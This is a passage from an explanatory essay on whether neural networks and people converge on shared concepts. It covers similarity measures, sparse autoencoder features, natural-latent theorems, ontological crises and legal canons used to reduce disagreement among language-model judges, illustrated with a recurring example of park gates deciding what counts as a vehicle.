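On the new network, the old probe computes half the vehicle score minus 0.87 times the size, so it classifies the pram as a vehicle and the car as something else. A probe refitted to the new network returns the original scores exactly, because only the coordinates have changed. Someone who saw only the cosine of 0.5 might have wrongly concluded that the network had partly lost the concept of a vehicle.

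A successful refit doesn't prove that the concept is unchanged. The researcher can refit the probe only on labelled examples. If the new network responds to whether a thing needs a licence instead of to its wheels and size, a refitted probe could still separate every labelled car from every labelled pram. The difference would appear when the probe was tested on a quad bike that needs no licence.

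Whether two networks have the same representation depends on which transformations we ignore when comparing them. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim of convergence is neither true nor false until someone specifies them. If we ignore all linear transformations, two networks can match almost automatically in a small sample. With 1,000 photographs and 4,000 numbers per photograph, for instance, a linear map will usually turn any network's activity into any other's. But networks of different sizes and training will generally fail to match if we require all distances to be the same.

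A common compromise is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table with one row for each input and one column for each number in the first network's activity, and let Y be the same for the second network. After subtracting the average of each column, Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The top of the fraction measures how much the two networks' numbers vary together, and the bottom adjusts for how much each network's own numbers vary. The result lies between 0 and 1. It ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, so the two networks in the example have a CKA of exactly 1.

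Because CKA compares a layer's activity as a whole, it can miss a disagreement about one concept. Suppose two networks represent size identically, and the standard deviation of size in their activity is ten times that of the vehicle score. If their vehicle scores are unrelated to each other and to size, the CKA is 100² / (100² + 1), or 0.9999, even though the networks have almost nothing in common that is useful for a rule about vehicles.

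### Are networks converging?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different data for different purposes. The title refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. Photographs and captions would be such shadows, and capable networks would be learning to represent the things that cast them. Huh and colleagues argue that each extra task rules out some ways of representing the world, so few remain for a network that can do many tasks, and that larger networks are more likely to find the best one.

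"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured how similarly two networks represent the same pictures. For each picture, it found the ten others that each network represented most similarly, then calculated what share of the ten appeared on both lists. Among 78 vision models, those that performed better on a range of tasks were also more alike. More capable language models also matched vision models better when the language models read captions of the pictures the vision models saw.

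Huh and colleagues also cite model-stitching experiments, which join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a simple learned transformation between them. If the combined network works, the later layers can use a representation they were not trained on. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls this a rigorous test of whether two representations are interchangeable. One stitching experiment connected an encoder for English text to a decoder for French.

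More recent experiments have translated between different networks' embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks use to represent whole texts or images. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) cites a method from Jha and colleagues (2025) that learns to translate without matched pairs of examples. However, Koepke and colleagues think that results of this type come from restricted settings and do not extend to realistic collections of images and text. Successful tests also do not guarantee that translation will always work.

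Koepke and colleagues found that a vision model and a language model shared far fewer nearest neighbours when the collection of captioned pictures was larger. With 1,024 pictures, the models had 13.5 percent of their ten nearest neighbours in common. With 15 million, they had 0.8 percent. In a small collection, a picture of a car may have the same nearest neighbour in both models because only one other picture shows a car. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same model of car. When the researchers compared the nearest 1 percent of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, the overlap stayed stable as the collection grew. The two kinds of model therefore seem to share broad categories but arrange the things within them differently.

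Models of the same kind were much more alike. Six language models read descriptions of pictures from the same category, and the similarities they assigned to pairs of pictures correlated at 0.94 to 0.98. If the park used a different language model at each gate, both would probably organise descriptions of vehicles in much the same way, whereas a language model and a camera network might not. But language models tend to learn from much of the same text, which may explain part of the agreement. A model trained only on toy catalogues and one trained only on insurance policies might well be less alike.

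Some of the apparent convergence may come from how similarity is measured. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA is above zero even for unrelated networks, and that it rises as the number of activation dimensions grows relative to the number of inputs sampled. Many studies also compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck. Larger models are usually both wider and deeper, so these two effects alone can make them look more alike.

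To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and recalculate the highest score many times. They set τ to a score that about 5 percent of the shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is (observed − τ) / (1 − τ), or zero if that is negative, so an observed score of 0.6 with a τ of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour scores stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which things are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are, a weaker claim that they name after Plato's student Aristotle.

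Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, think the calibration may also remove real convergence. In one family of language models, it changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend kept its direction. They therefore regard convergence in the overall geometry as an open question. They also think the falling overlap in larger collections is at least partly an effect of scale, because a picture's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in one of a thousand. That is true, but when Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection in the same way for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models, the overlap fell far less.

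The best-supported form of convergence is therefore in relations such as "closer to this than to that". *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) also favours relations over distances. Shi and colleagues prove something similar for a simplified mathematical model, in which two learners with different training objectives come to agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. (Some trained networks that did not meet the assumptions of their theorems behaved differently from what the theorems predict.)

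This distinction can determine whether a skateboard counts as a vehicle at a gate. Two networks might both represent a skateboard as more like roller skates than like a bicycle, and more like a bicycle than like a car. If each network classifies anything within a fixed distance of a typical car as a vehicle, its classification of the skateboard depends on the distance, which may differ between the networks.

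Even perfect alignment between networks would not show what their shared representation is about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that without a further criterion for what determines a representation's content, researchers may mistake a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. If two versions of the imaginary SmartCredit learned from the same mislabelled loan applications, their representations could match closely and both encode the wrong property.

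### One network, two lists of features

Comparing SAE features one at a time may not avoid the problem with overall scores, because two SAEs can give different lists of features for the same network. Paulo and Belrose (2025) found this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs on the same layer, with the same text in the same order, and changed only the random numbers with which each SAE started.

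Each feature in an SAE has one direction for detecting it in the activity and another for writing it back into the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two SAEs so that the pairs were as similar as possible overall, and counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both directions. Cosine is a fair measure here because both SAEs describe the same activity, so one set of directions can't be a rotated version of the other. Two SAEs with about 32,000 features each, trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of them. For the larger Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared 30 percent. When they trained nine SAEs on the small model, about 35 percent of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others.

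Some of the missing features were meaningful. In one SAE, a feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. A researcher with only the second SAE would not have found the feature for court citations, even though both SAEs were applied to the same network.

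This result is evidence about the measuring tool, because it came from only one network, though people sometimes cite it against the idea that networks converge. If a researcher finds a "vehicle" feature in the north gate's network but not in the south gate's, the difference may lie in the networks or in the SAEs. Paulo and Belrose regard SAE features as a useful way to divide up a network's activity, not as a complete list of what the network uses. The design of the SAE also matters. Earlier studies of GPT-2, another small model, used smaller SAEs of an older type and found that over 90 percent of features were shared.

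### What happens to features during training?

A network starts training with random weights, so its concepts have to form during training. To track how they form, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, trained a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each of a series of snapshots. They started each SAE from the weights of the previous one so that every feature kept its number. They could then compare which inputs activated the same-numbered feature in each snapshot.

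Some features responded to a single word, such as "century", throughout. Others started as noise and gradually became coherent. One of these came to represent user authentication, covering both the word "authentication" and the code "getRole()". In a third group, the same number stood for one word early on and for another word or a broader concept later. The Gene Ontology's editors revised the term for programmed cell death but never changed its subject in this way.

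Features also kept changing direction after their subjects had settled, and their directions became fully stable only late in training. Much of that movement resembles the rotation example, because a feature can respond to the same inputs while its direction changes. Tracking directions alone would therefore overestimate how much the concepts had changed. Tracking only feature numbers would miss some real changes, because a feature can keep its number while its subject changes.

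Starting each SAE from the last one makes it easier to keep feature numbers consistent across snapshots, but it could also make features look more continuous than they are. Xu and colleagues ran additional checks and concluded that their method had not created the convergence they saw. Researchers can also use a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns one list of features for several snapshots at once. It gives each feature a separate direction in each snapshot, so a researcher can see where the feature is strong and where it is absent without matching separate lists afterwards.

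*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around a specific point in training, while more complex ones emerge later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared snapshots of Pythia taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens (fragments of text). Features that detected particular tokens gave way to ones for grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving, so a model's representations can change while its test score stays the same.

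Counting features by type can hide such changes, because the counts can be similar at two stages of training even when the features respond to different things. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) describes a model that learned English and Japanese. Features that responded to both languages were common early in training, became less common, and then became common again. The early ones responded to random fragments in both languages, while the late ones responded to words with corresponding meanings.

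Engineers can also use a crosscoder to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, with the two versions in place of the snapshots. A feature that is strong in only one version may be one that fine-tuning added or removed. Engineers should still check this by another method, because the crosscoder is also learned and might divide up the activity differently if retrained.

Fine-tuning can change a network's representations. Huh and colleagues found that the representations in CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, matched those in language models particularly well, but less well after CLIP was fine-tuned to sort pictures into a fixed set of categories. If the city fine-tunes its gate model every month, it would be sensible to refit any probes each time and test them on examples not used for the refit.

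### How many concepts of a finch?

People who share a word may not share a concept either. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 Americans online and assigned each person one of ten animals or one of ten politicians. A person assigned the finch answered 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants saw each question twice and gave the same answer both times 88 percent of the time, so they were not answering at random.

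The researchers then grouped people whose answers followed the same pattern. Their statistical model added a group only if it improved the explanation of the answers enough to justify the extra complexity, and it allowed for inconsistency in people's repeated answers. With about 90 people per word, the model found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. Marti and colleagues estimated how many groups the sample had missed with a formula that ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species. They concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning in the population.

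Two randomly chosen people had a 14 to 70 percent chance of belonging to the same group, depending on the animal, and a 13 to 33 percent chance for politicians. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", and their answers showed similar numbers of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether they are graceful.

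Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. For each answer, they guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. The average guess was about two-thirds regardless of how many people actually agreed, and it rose only for questions on which at least 80 percent did. Even when almost nobody agreed with them, most participants thought they were in the majority.

People whose concepts differ in this sense may still apply them to the same animals. Two people can disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin but agree on which birds are finches. The finding is closer to a low alignment score between two networks than to a dispute about which cases a rule covers, and people evidently manage everyday conversation despite such differences. *Avoiding Conflict*, an article on how speakers coordinate, argues that they can coordinate without agreeing on concepts.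 Requiring two AI systems to have identical representations before they apply the same rule would therefore be too strict, since people could not meet that standard. People's overconfidence that others share their concepts is more worrying, because it leaves them no reason to discuss the cases on which they differ.

### Is a feature's label another identifier?

A researcher's label for a feature can encourage the same assumption. People can repeat the label "vehicles" in papers and safety reports without checking which inputs activate the feature. In that respect the label is like park:Vehicle, except that it has no published axioms.

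Paulo and Belrose give an example of two features, from different SAEs, whose labels match better than the features do. An automated system described one as responding to percent symbols that mark proportions or rates, and the other as responding to a percentage symbol denoting a proportion. The features' cosine similarity was 0.75, an angle of about 41 degrees. They probably respond to many of the same texts, but the labels don't show where they differ.

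Labels can also describe a single feature rather inaccurately. Paulo and Belrose measured how well each label distinguished 100 texts that activated the feature from 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72, while guessing would give about 0.5.

Feature labels are least reliable for doubtful cases, because researchers usually choose them by looking at the inputs that activate a feature most. Xu and colleagues, for instance, typically used the top 25. If those are all cars and lorries, "vehicles" fairly describes what Hart would call the core. But we can't tell from the label whether a skateboard activates the feature weakly or not at all. Two networks could therefore each have a feature fairly labelled "vehicles" and still differ on every doubtful case, which Hart would call the penumbra.

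### When does an internal difference change a verdict?

Usama and Chang tested whether language models with similar internal representations also give similar answers. They compared 91 pairs of models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. The models' representations appeared more similar when their answers differed. Average CKA, a measure of representational similarity, was 0.951 when the two models in a pair gave different answers and 0.906 when they gave the same answer.

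The measure may partly explain that result. Each comparison used at most a few hundred problems and networks with thousands of numbers per layer, and Gröger and colleagues found that CKA is inflated under these conditions. In one check, untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864, while trained networks scored 0.612. A high CKA in this experiment is therefore weak evidence of a shared concept.

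Comparing different stages of the same models is more informative. Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. The models seem to have represented the questions similarly and diverged as they computed their answers. Similarly, two gate networks might have almost identical representations of an electric bicycle and differ only in the later layers that produce "admit" or "bar".

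A network may also hold information that its verdicts barely depend on. When Usama and Chang removed the directions in the models' activity that best predicted a correct answer, only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers changed. Those directions may have held little information to begin with, since the probe did only slightly better than always guessing the more common outcome when transferred between models. The method is still good, because an engineer can use it to test whether a gate's verdict depends on its "vehicle" direction, which a probe alone cannot show. The engineer would alter the activity along that direction and see whether the verdict changes.

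Internal differences between two networks are harmless if they are like a rotation of coordinates, because each network's later layers can use its own coordinates. Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun and colleagues (2025) that how similar two networks are internally can be completely unrelated to how similarly they behave. Differences are dangerous when the networks rely on different features that occurred together in training but later occur separately. For example, a network that relies on wheels and one that relies on licences will agree for as long as everything with wheels needs a licence.

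We might be able to answer the question about Sol and Luna without looking inside the models if OpenAI published each model's score for every post. Changing a threshold would make their verdicts agree on every post if both models ranked the posts in the same order, but not if the rankings differed. Suppose the north gate gives an electric bicycle a higher vehicle score than a mobility scooter, and the south gate does the reverse. If the city wants to bar the bicycle and admit the scooter, it can set a threshold that does this at the north gate but not at the south gate.

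## When is translation between two agents' concepts guaranteed?

Comparing two models' scores can show how they rank things that have already been tested. We would need a mathematical argument to know that one system's concept can always be worked out from another's. Wentworth and Lorell give one in *Natural Latents* (2025) for an idealised case in which two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions but may explain them with different hidden variables.

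### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of two observables, X₁ and X₂, which might be two photographs of an object or two parts of a gas. For any combination of values of X₁ and X₂, the two models give the same probability. Each model also contains a latent variable, which the agent doesn't observe directly but uses to explain why the observables are related. Alice doesn't know which latent variable Bob uses, but she wants to be sure that hers is a function of his, so that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

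A variable Λ *mediates* between the observables if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A natural latent is a variable Λ that meets two conditions. First, someone who knows Λ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁. Second, Λ is *redundant*, which means that each observable is enough to determine it, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

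Wentworth and Lorell assume that both agents' variables mediate. They prove that Alice's variable is a function of every variable Bob might use if and only if hers is a natural latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed states of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Either region alone is enough to work out the temperature very precisely, so temperature is redundant to a close approximation. It also mediates, because once Alice knows the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region tell her almost nothing more about those in the other. Even if Bob has never heard of temperature and instead keeps a list of every molecule's speed in the first region, Alice's variable can be calculated from his list.

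Each value of Bob's variable must correspond to only one temperature. If one value were compatible with both a hot gas and a cold one, there would be some chance that the first region looked hot and the second cold, because the two regions are independent given that value. But the two regions always give the same temperature, so this can't happen.

The proof in the other direction assumes that Alice's variable is a function of each variable Bob might use. Bob can use X₁ itself, because anyone who already knows X₁ learns nothing about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂, so it is redundant.

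A reader of the forum version of *Natural Latents* explained why the theorem must assume that Alice's variable mediates. Otherwise, she could use a variable that always equals 7, which Bob could translate perfectly but which would explain nothing. Another exchange there established that the argument needs at least two observables, because the proof compares what each reveals.

If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable is a function of the other's, so the two contain the same information. Otherwise, translation is guaranteed in only one direction. For example, temperature can be calculated from Bob's list of speeds, but the list cannot be recovered from the temperature.

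### How much error does the guarantee allow?

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. It uses conditional entropy, H(A | B), which is the average uncertainty about A, in bits, that remains after someone learns B. Let ε_red be the most uncertainty that either observable leaves about Alice's variable, and let ε_med measure how far Bob's variable falls short of perfect mediation. Then

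H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

In their worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side comes up more often in each. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The more common side is nearly redundant, because the batches disagree only about 2 percent of the time, when the coin is almost fair. Knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side was more common in the first. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits, and a more careful calculation halves this bound.

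These figures are averages, so rare cases hardly affect them. Suppose the park's two gates disagree about every delivery robot but agree about everything else, and robots make up one arrival in 10,000. Knowing one gate's verdict then leaves at most 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about the other's. By this measure, the gates' concepts are almost identical.

The theorem also tolerates less mismatch in the agents' predictions than in their variables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post by the same researchers, discusses what happens when the predictions match only approximately. A reader of the 2025 paper hoped that a superintelligent AI would need concepts corresponding to ours wherever its predictions were only slightly better. The researchers replied in the forum discussion that the theorems do not always hold when predictions differ slightly. They expect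 the problem to arise when agents update on new information, though they think a version of the theory based on the lengths of computer programs avoids it.

Redundancy is a demanding condition too. In a comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a reader imagines that the temperature affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether someone has goose pimples. Temperature explains why the two go together. Once we have seen the mirror, we learn almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, but we still don't know what the temperature is. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable like this a stochastic natural latent. They conjectured that whenever one exists, a coarser variable meets the stricter condition. In this example, the coarser variable would be whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror, provided that goose pimples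 appear at about the same temperatures.

They announced a proof in August 2025, but Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that Lorell developed with the help of language models. It shows that the total error of the coarser variable is at most 1,771 times that of the original, and contributors have since reduced the factor to 96. At that factor, an original error of 0.01 bits still allows an error of 0.96 bits in the coarser variable, when complete ignorance about a yes-or-no question is only 1 bit. Numerical searches suggest that the true factor is close to 2, which would make the result much more useful.

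### Two bits that agree 90 percent of the time

The guarantee can fail completely in a very simple case. Suppose that half of the things arriving at the park have a motor and half need a number plate, and that the two properties usually go together:

| | Needs a plate | Needs no plate |
|---|---|---|
| Has a motor | 45% | 5% |
| Has no motor | 5% | 45% |

Both gates' systems predict from this table, so they make the same predictions. The north gate's system uses the identifier park:Vehicle for having a motor, and the south gate's system uses it for needing a plate. Each gate's variable mediates, for the same trivial reason that Bob could use X₁. But neither variable is redundant, because knowing whether a thing needs a plate isn't enough to tell for certain whether it has a motor.

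The gates therefore apply park:Vehicle differently to one arrival in ten. The north gate bars an electric bicycle that needs no plate and admits a trailer that needs one, while the south gate does the reverse. The uncertainty that each variable leaves about the other is

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.47 bits

Watching more arrivals would not help, because it would only confirm a table both systems already have. Both systems can also satisfy an axiom that every car is a vehicle, because cars both have motors and need plates.

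Having the gates look for a natural latent would not solve the problem, because this table has no good one. In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (2026), Harwood and Gillen calculate the errors of the obvious candidates. A variable that copies one of the bits mediates perfectly, but its redundancy error is 0.47 bits. A constant is perfectly redundant but leaves all 0.53 bits of dependence between the two bits unexplained. In a comment on Lorell's post, Claude Opus 5 shows that every other non-constant function of the two bits has a redundancy error at least as large as the copy's.

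Translation is easier to guarantee when things have many features that depend on a hidden kind. Suppose there are two kinds of thing, and each of 22 features independently matches a thing's kind 90 percent of the time. Someone who guesses the kind from the majority of any eleven features will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. The kind is then very nearly a natural latent between one half of the features and the other. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations in this way, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a biased die as two batches of 500. Cars may be easy to agree on partly because they share so many features. A skateboard has only some of those features, so different halves of the list could suggest different answers.

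### Which terms in a rule can be translated?

Another agent can have the information needed to apply a term in a rule even if the term isn't a full natural latent. The first half of the proof requires only that Alice's variable is redundant and that Bob's mediates. For example, a photograph of an object's front or one of its side is enough to tell whether it is a car, so that fact is redundant across the two photographs. It doesn't mediate between them, because both also show the object's colour and the weather. But if Bob's variable does mediate, meaning it explains everything that connects the two photographs, it must determine whether the object is a car.

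A reader in the *Natural Latents* discussion suggested a use for this. People could send an AI to make observations and then read what they care about from the AI's variable, without seeing the observations. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not come close to determining.

"Harm" seems to be one of these. Suppose the observables are a person's medical record and bank statements. A broken leg appears in the first and a fraud in the second, so neither alone is enough to tell whether the person has been harmed. A narrower term, such as "broken leg", might pass the test if the observables were an X-ray and a surgeon's notes. But a rule that used only such narrow terms would leave out much of what it is meant to prevent.

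"Vehicle for the purposes of this rule" fails for a different reason. Two photographs of a skateboard do not show what the city would decide about it. If the city rules on skateboards and publishes the decision in a register and on a sign, the ruling is redundant in the sense that either source is enough to learn it. This works only for things the city has already ruled on.

Even when a term passes the test, the theorem does not identify which of the other agent's variables the term refers to. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents "still need to do the hard work" of matching words to natural latents and to parts of the world. Suppose the south gate's programmer reverses a setting, so that park:Vehicle is true of everything that is not a vehicle. Each gate's variable can still be computed exactly from the other's, but the south gate bars pedestrians and admits lorries. Like Lewis's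 eligible classes, natural latents narrow down what a word could plausibly mean, but somebody still has to show each system how the word is used.

The theorem also assumes that the agents divide their data in the same way. If one system learns from photographs and another from insurance claims, it is not obvious which two observables they share. We also don't know whether a trained network contains a variable that fully explains the connection between any two of its inputs. The theorem does not show that training produces natural latents, although Wentworth and Lorell cite the apparent convergence of neural networks as a reason to look for guarantees. When someone asked about applications to AI safety, one of them replied that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models was "probably very deeply confused" about the subject. Wentworth and Lorell plan to develop a general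 theory of agents first.

### A goal that outlives its ontology

An agent may need to translate its own concepts when it replaces its model of the world. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). In this literature, an ontology is an agent's own model of the world, not a published vocabulary. De Blanc imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it can no longer tell whether it is achieving the goal.

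Temperature is a fortunate example, because a natural latent should carry over to any new model that makes the same predictions and explains how the observables are related. De Blanc wanted a method that would also work without such a guarantee. His programmers assign a value to each state in the old model. He then looks for a map φ that takes each state in the new model to a probability distribution over old states. The value of a new state is the average value of the old states it maps to:

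U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

where the sum runs over the old states t.

To find φ, he introduces a second map, from old states to new ones, and chooses the two maps so that each model can simulate the other as accurately as possible. For example, the agent can translate a new state into the old model, use that model to predict what would happen if it moved left, and translate the prediction back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree about what the agent will see.

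De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs with random starting points matched each end to the same end of the old corridor. It matched the new second and fourth positions to the old second and third, and split the new middle position almost equally between those two. The goal carried over as most people would expect, with a value of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else.

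The example works well because the agent can detect when it has reached the end. Suppose its programmers had instead forbidden it to stand in the third of the four positions. With the same map, the fourth of the five new positions is fully forbidden and the middle one is 49.6 percent forbidden. Somebody would have to decide whether the agent may stand in the middle position, much as the city has to decide about the skateboard.

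De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and actions, and requires too much computation for large ontologies. It also looks for the map that best preserves predictions, which may not be the one that best preserves what the programmers wanted. De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

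### Concepts that split, merge and spread

Natural latents represent a concept as a single variable, but most human concepts form hierarchies. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for hierarchies, and *A Summary of Condensation and Its Relation to Natural Latents* (2026) explains it with an example. A program generates 36 points in four clusters, which form two groups. A good model has a variable for each group's position, one for each cluster's position, and one for the shape that all the clusters share. Each variable is attached only to the points it affects. For any set of points, the variables attached to those points should contain as little information as possible beyond what the points reveal.

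If two agents' models both do this perfectly, each concept in one can be computed from its counterpart in the other. A concept here includes the broader variables above it in the hierarchy. Natural latents are a special case. When the models are imperfect, some of a concept's information can end up in neighbouring concepts, so it may take several of Bob's concepts to recover one of Alice's. As with natural latents, the agents have to start from observables they agree on. *Condensation and Relevance* gives scientific instrument readings as an example.

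In *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025), Zheng and colleagues prove that a learner can identify hidden concepts without assuming their type if the classes in its data are diverse enough. If the data do not meet this condition everywhere, comparing particular classes can still identify some of the concepts.

None of these results describes how a concept changes as new cases arrive. Zhengmian Hu, a researcher at Adobe, proposes an account of this in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025). His examples of change include the reclassification of Pluto and the discovery that the morning and evening stars are the same object. He measures the information in a record x by K(x), the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A concept is part of an agent's total experience. If experience I divides into two concepts, P₁ and P₂, an agent that has any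 two of the three must be able to reconstruct the third. The cost of dividing it this way is the excess information:

K(P₁) + K(P₂) − K(I)

The excess is close to zero if the two concepts have almost nothing in common and add nothing that was not in the original experience. In the simplest case, the agent assigns each new piece of experience to whichever concept allows a shorter description of it. If a delivery robot takes less explaining to someone who knows about vehicles than to someone who knows about pedestrians, the agent classifies it as a vehicle. The agent may reverse this later if it finds a better description. As the agent repeats this process, its concepts grow, shrink, split and merge.

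Hu also explains how one agent could pass a concept to another by sending little information. If two agents watch the same video and one points out the cat in the first frame, the other can use the same competitive procedure to find the cat in every later frame. The first agent sends only a short seed. Hu proves that a short seed can pick out only a division with low excess information. A concept that divides experience awkwardly, such as "vehicle, except those the council exempted in 2019", would presumably need a longer seed.

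This proposal fits how people teach words better than a fixed definition does, but it depends on both agents having similar experience and using the same procedure. No program can calculate K exactly, so each agent has to use an imperfect compression method. Two agents with different methods could start from the same seed and assign the delivery robot to different concepts.

The shortest description may also give the wrong answer for a rule. A mobility scooter is probably easier to describe to someone who knows about motorcycles than to someone who knows about walking frames, but the city may want its gates to treat it like a walking frame.

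## What brings different interpreters closer together?

The city can tell both gates to treat a mobility scooter like a walking frame, but that settles only the case of mobility scooters. To make the gates agree on cases the city has not yet considered, it has to change something more general, such as the wording of the rule, how the gates interpret it, or the other material they use when the rule is unclear. Courts have long used all of these methods, and AI researchers have started to test them on language models.

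### Telling interpreters how to read

Courts have developed canons of construction, general instructions for reading legal texts. One canon is to treat a list as complete, so that a ban on "cars, lorries and motorcycles" does not cover quad bikes. Another is to assume that every word in a rule adds something to its meaning. He et al. rewrote ten canons from *Reading Law*, a handbook by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner, as instructions for language models. They added the two instructions they had used to find the models' default readings, one to follow a rule's purpose and one to keep to its text.

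They tested these twelve instructions on the five rules their panel of five models had disagreed on most. Each model judged 5,000 conversations under each rule, once without an instruction and once with each of the twelve. The table shows the average entropy of the panel's verdicts, which is 0 when all five models agree and 0.97 bits when they split three to two.

| What the rule requires of an answer | No instruction | Most effective instruction | Entropy with it |
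|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a right to universal equality | 0.81 | Treat lists as complete | 0.55 |
| Show a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | Give every word some effect | 0.57 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | Treat lists as complete | 0.43 |
| Make few unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | Follow the purpose, or make the parts compatible | 0.40 |
| Show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | Make the parts compatible | 0.42 |

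Disagreement fell in 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and instruction, and rose slightly in three. No single instruction was best for every rule. Treating lists as complete helped most with the rule on equality but made no difference to the rule on caution. Even the best instructions left an average of 0.55 bits of disagreement. A split among five judges contributes at most 0.97 bits, so the panel still split on more than half of the conversations.

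An instruction can also create disagreement where there was none. For the rule about humanity's benefit, all twelve instructions lowered the average entropy. But with eleven of them, the conversations on which the models had agreed became more divided, and by a larger amount than the disputed conversations became less so. The overall average still fell because the panel had originally disagreed about 86 percent of the conversations. (Some of this is unavoidable, since a unanimous panel can only become more divided.)

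The instructions also need interpreting. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) quotes Hart's remark that canons "cannot, any more than other rules, provide for their own interpretation". For example, the instruction to keep to the text tells a model to rely on common dictionary definitions and to consider what a reasonable person would conclude. Two models may differ over what a reasonable person would conclude about a skateboard.

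If the city chose the canon that produced the most agreement, it might get a reading it did not want. Two gates that treated "cars, lorries and motorcycles" as a complete list would both admit a quad bike, even if the city had left quad bikes out by mistake.

### Rewriting the rule

When a law is unclear, a legislature can amend it or a government agency can issue more precise regulations. He et al. automated this kind of revision. A small language model proposed new wordings for a rule, and a larger one judged conversations under each wording, following each of the twelve reading instructions in turn. The best wording was the one for which the judgments differed least across the twelve instructions.

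They tried two versions. In one, the small model was given three conversations that had caused disagreement, wrote ten revisions, and continued from the best one, for up to ten rounds. In the other, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, with most of the reward for agreement among the readings and a fifth for staying close to the original wording.

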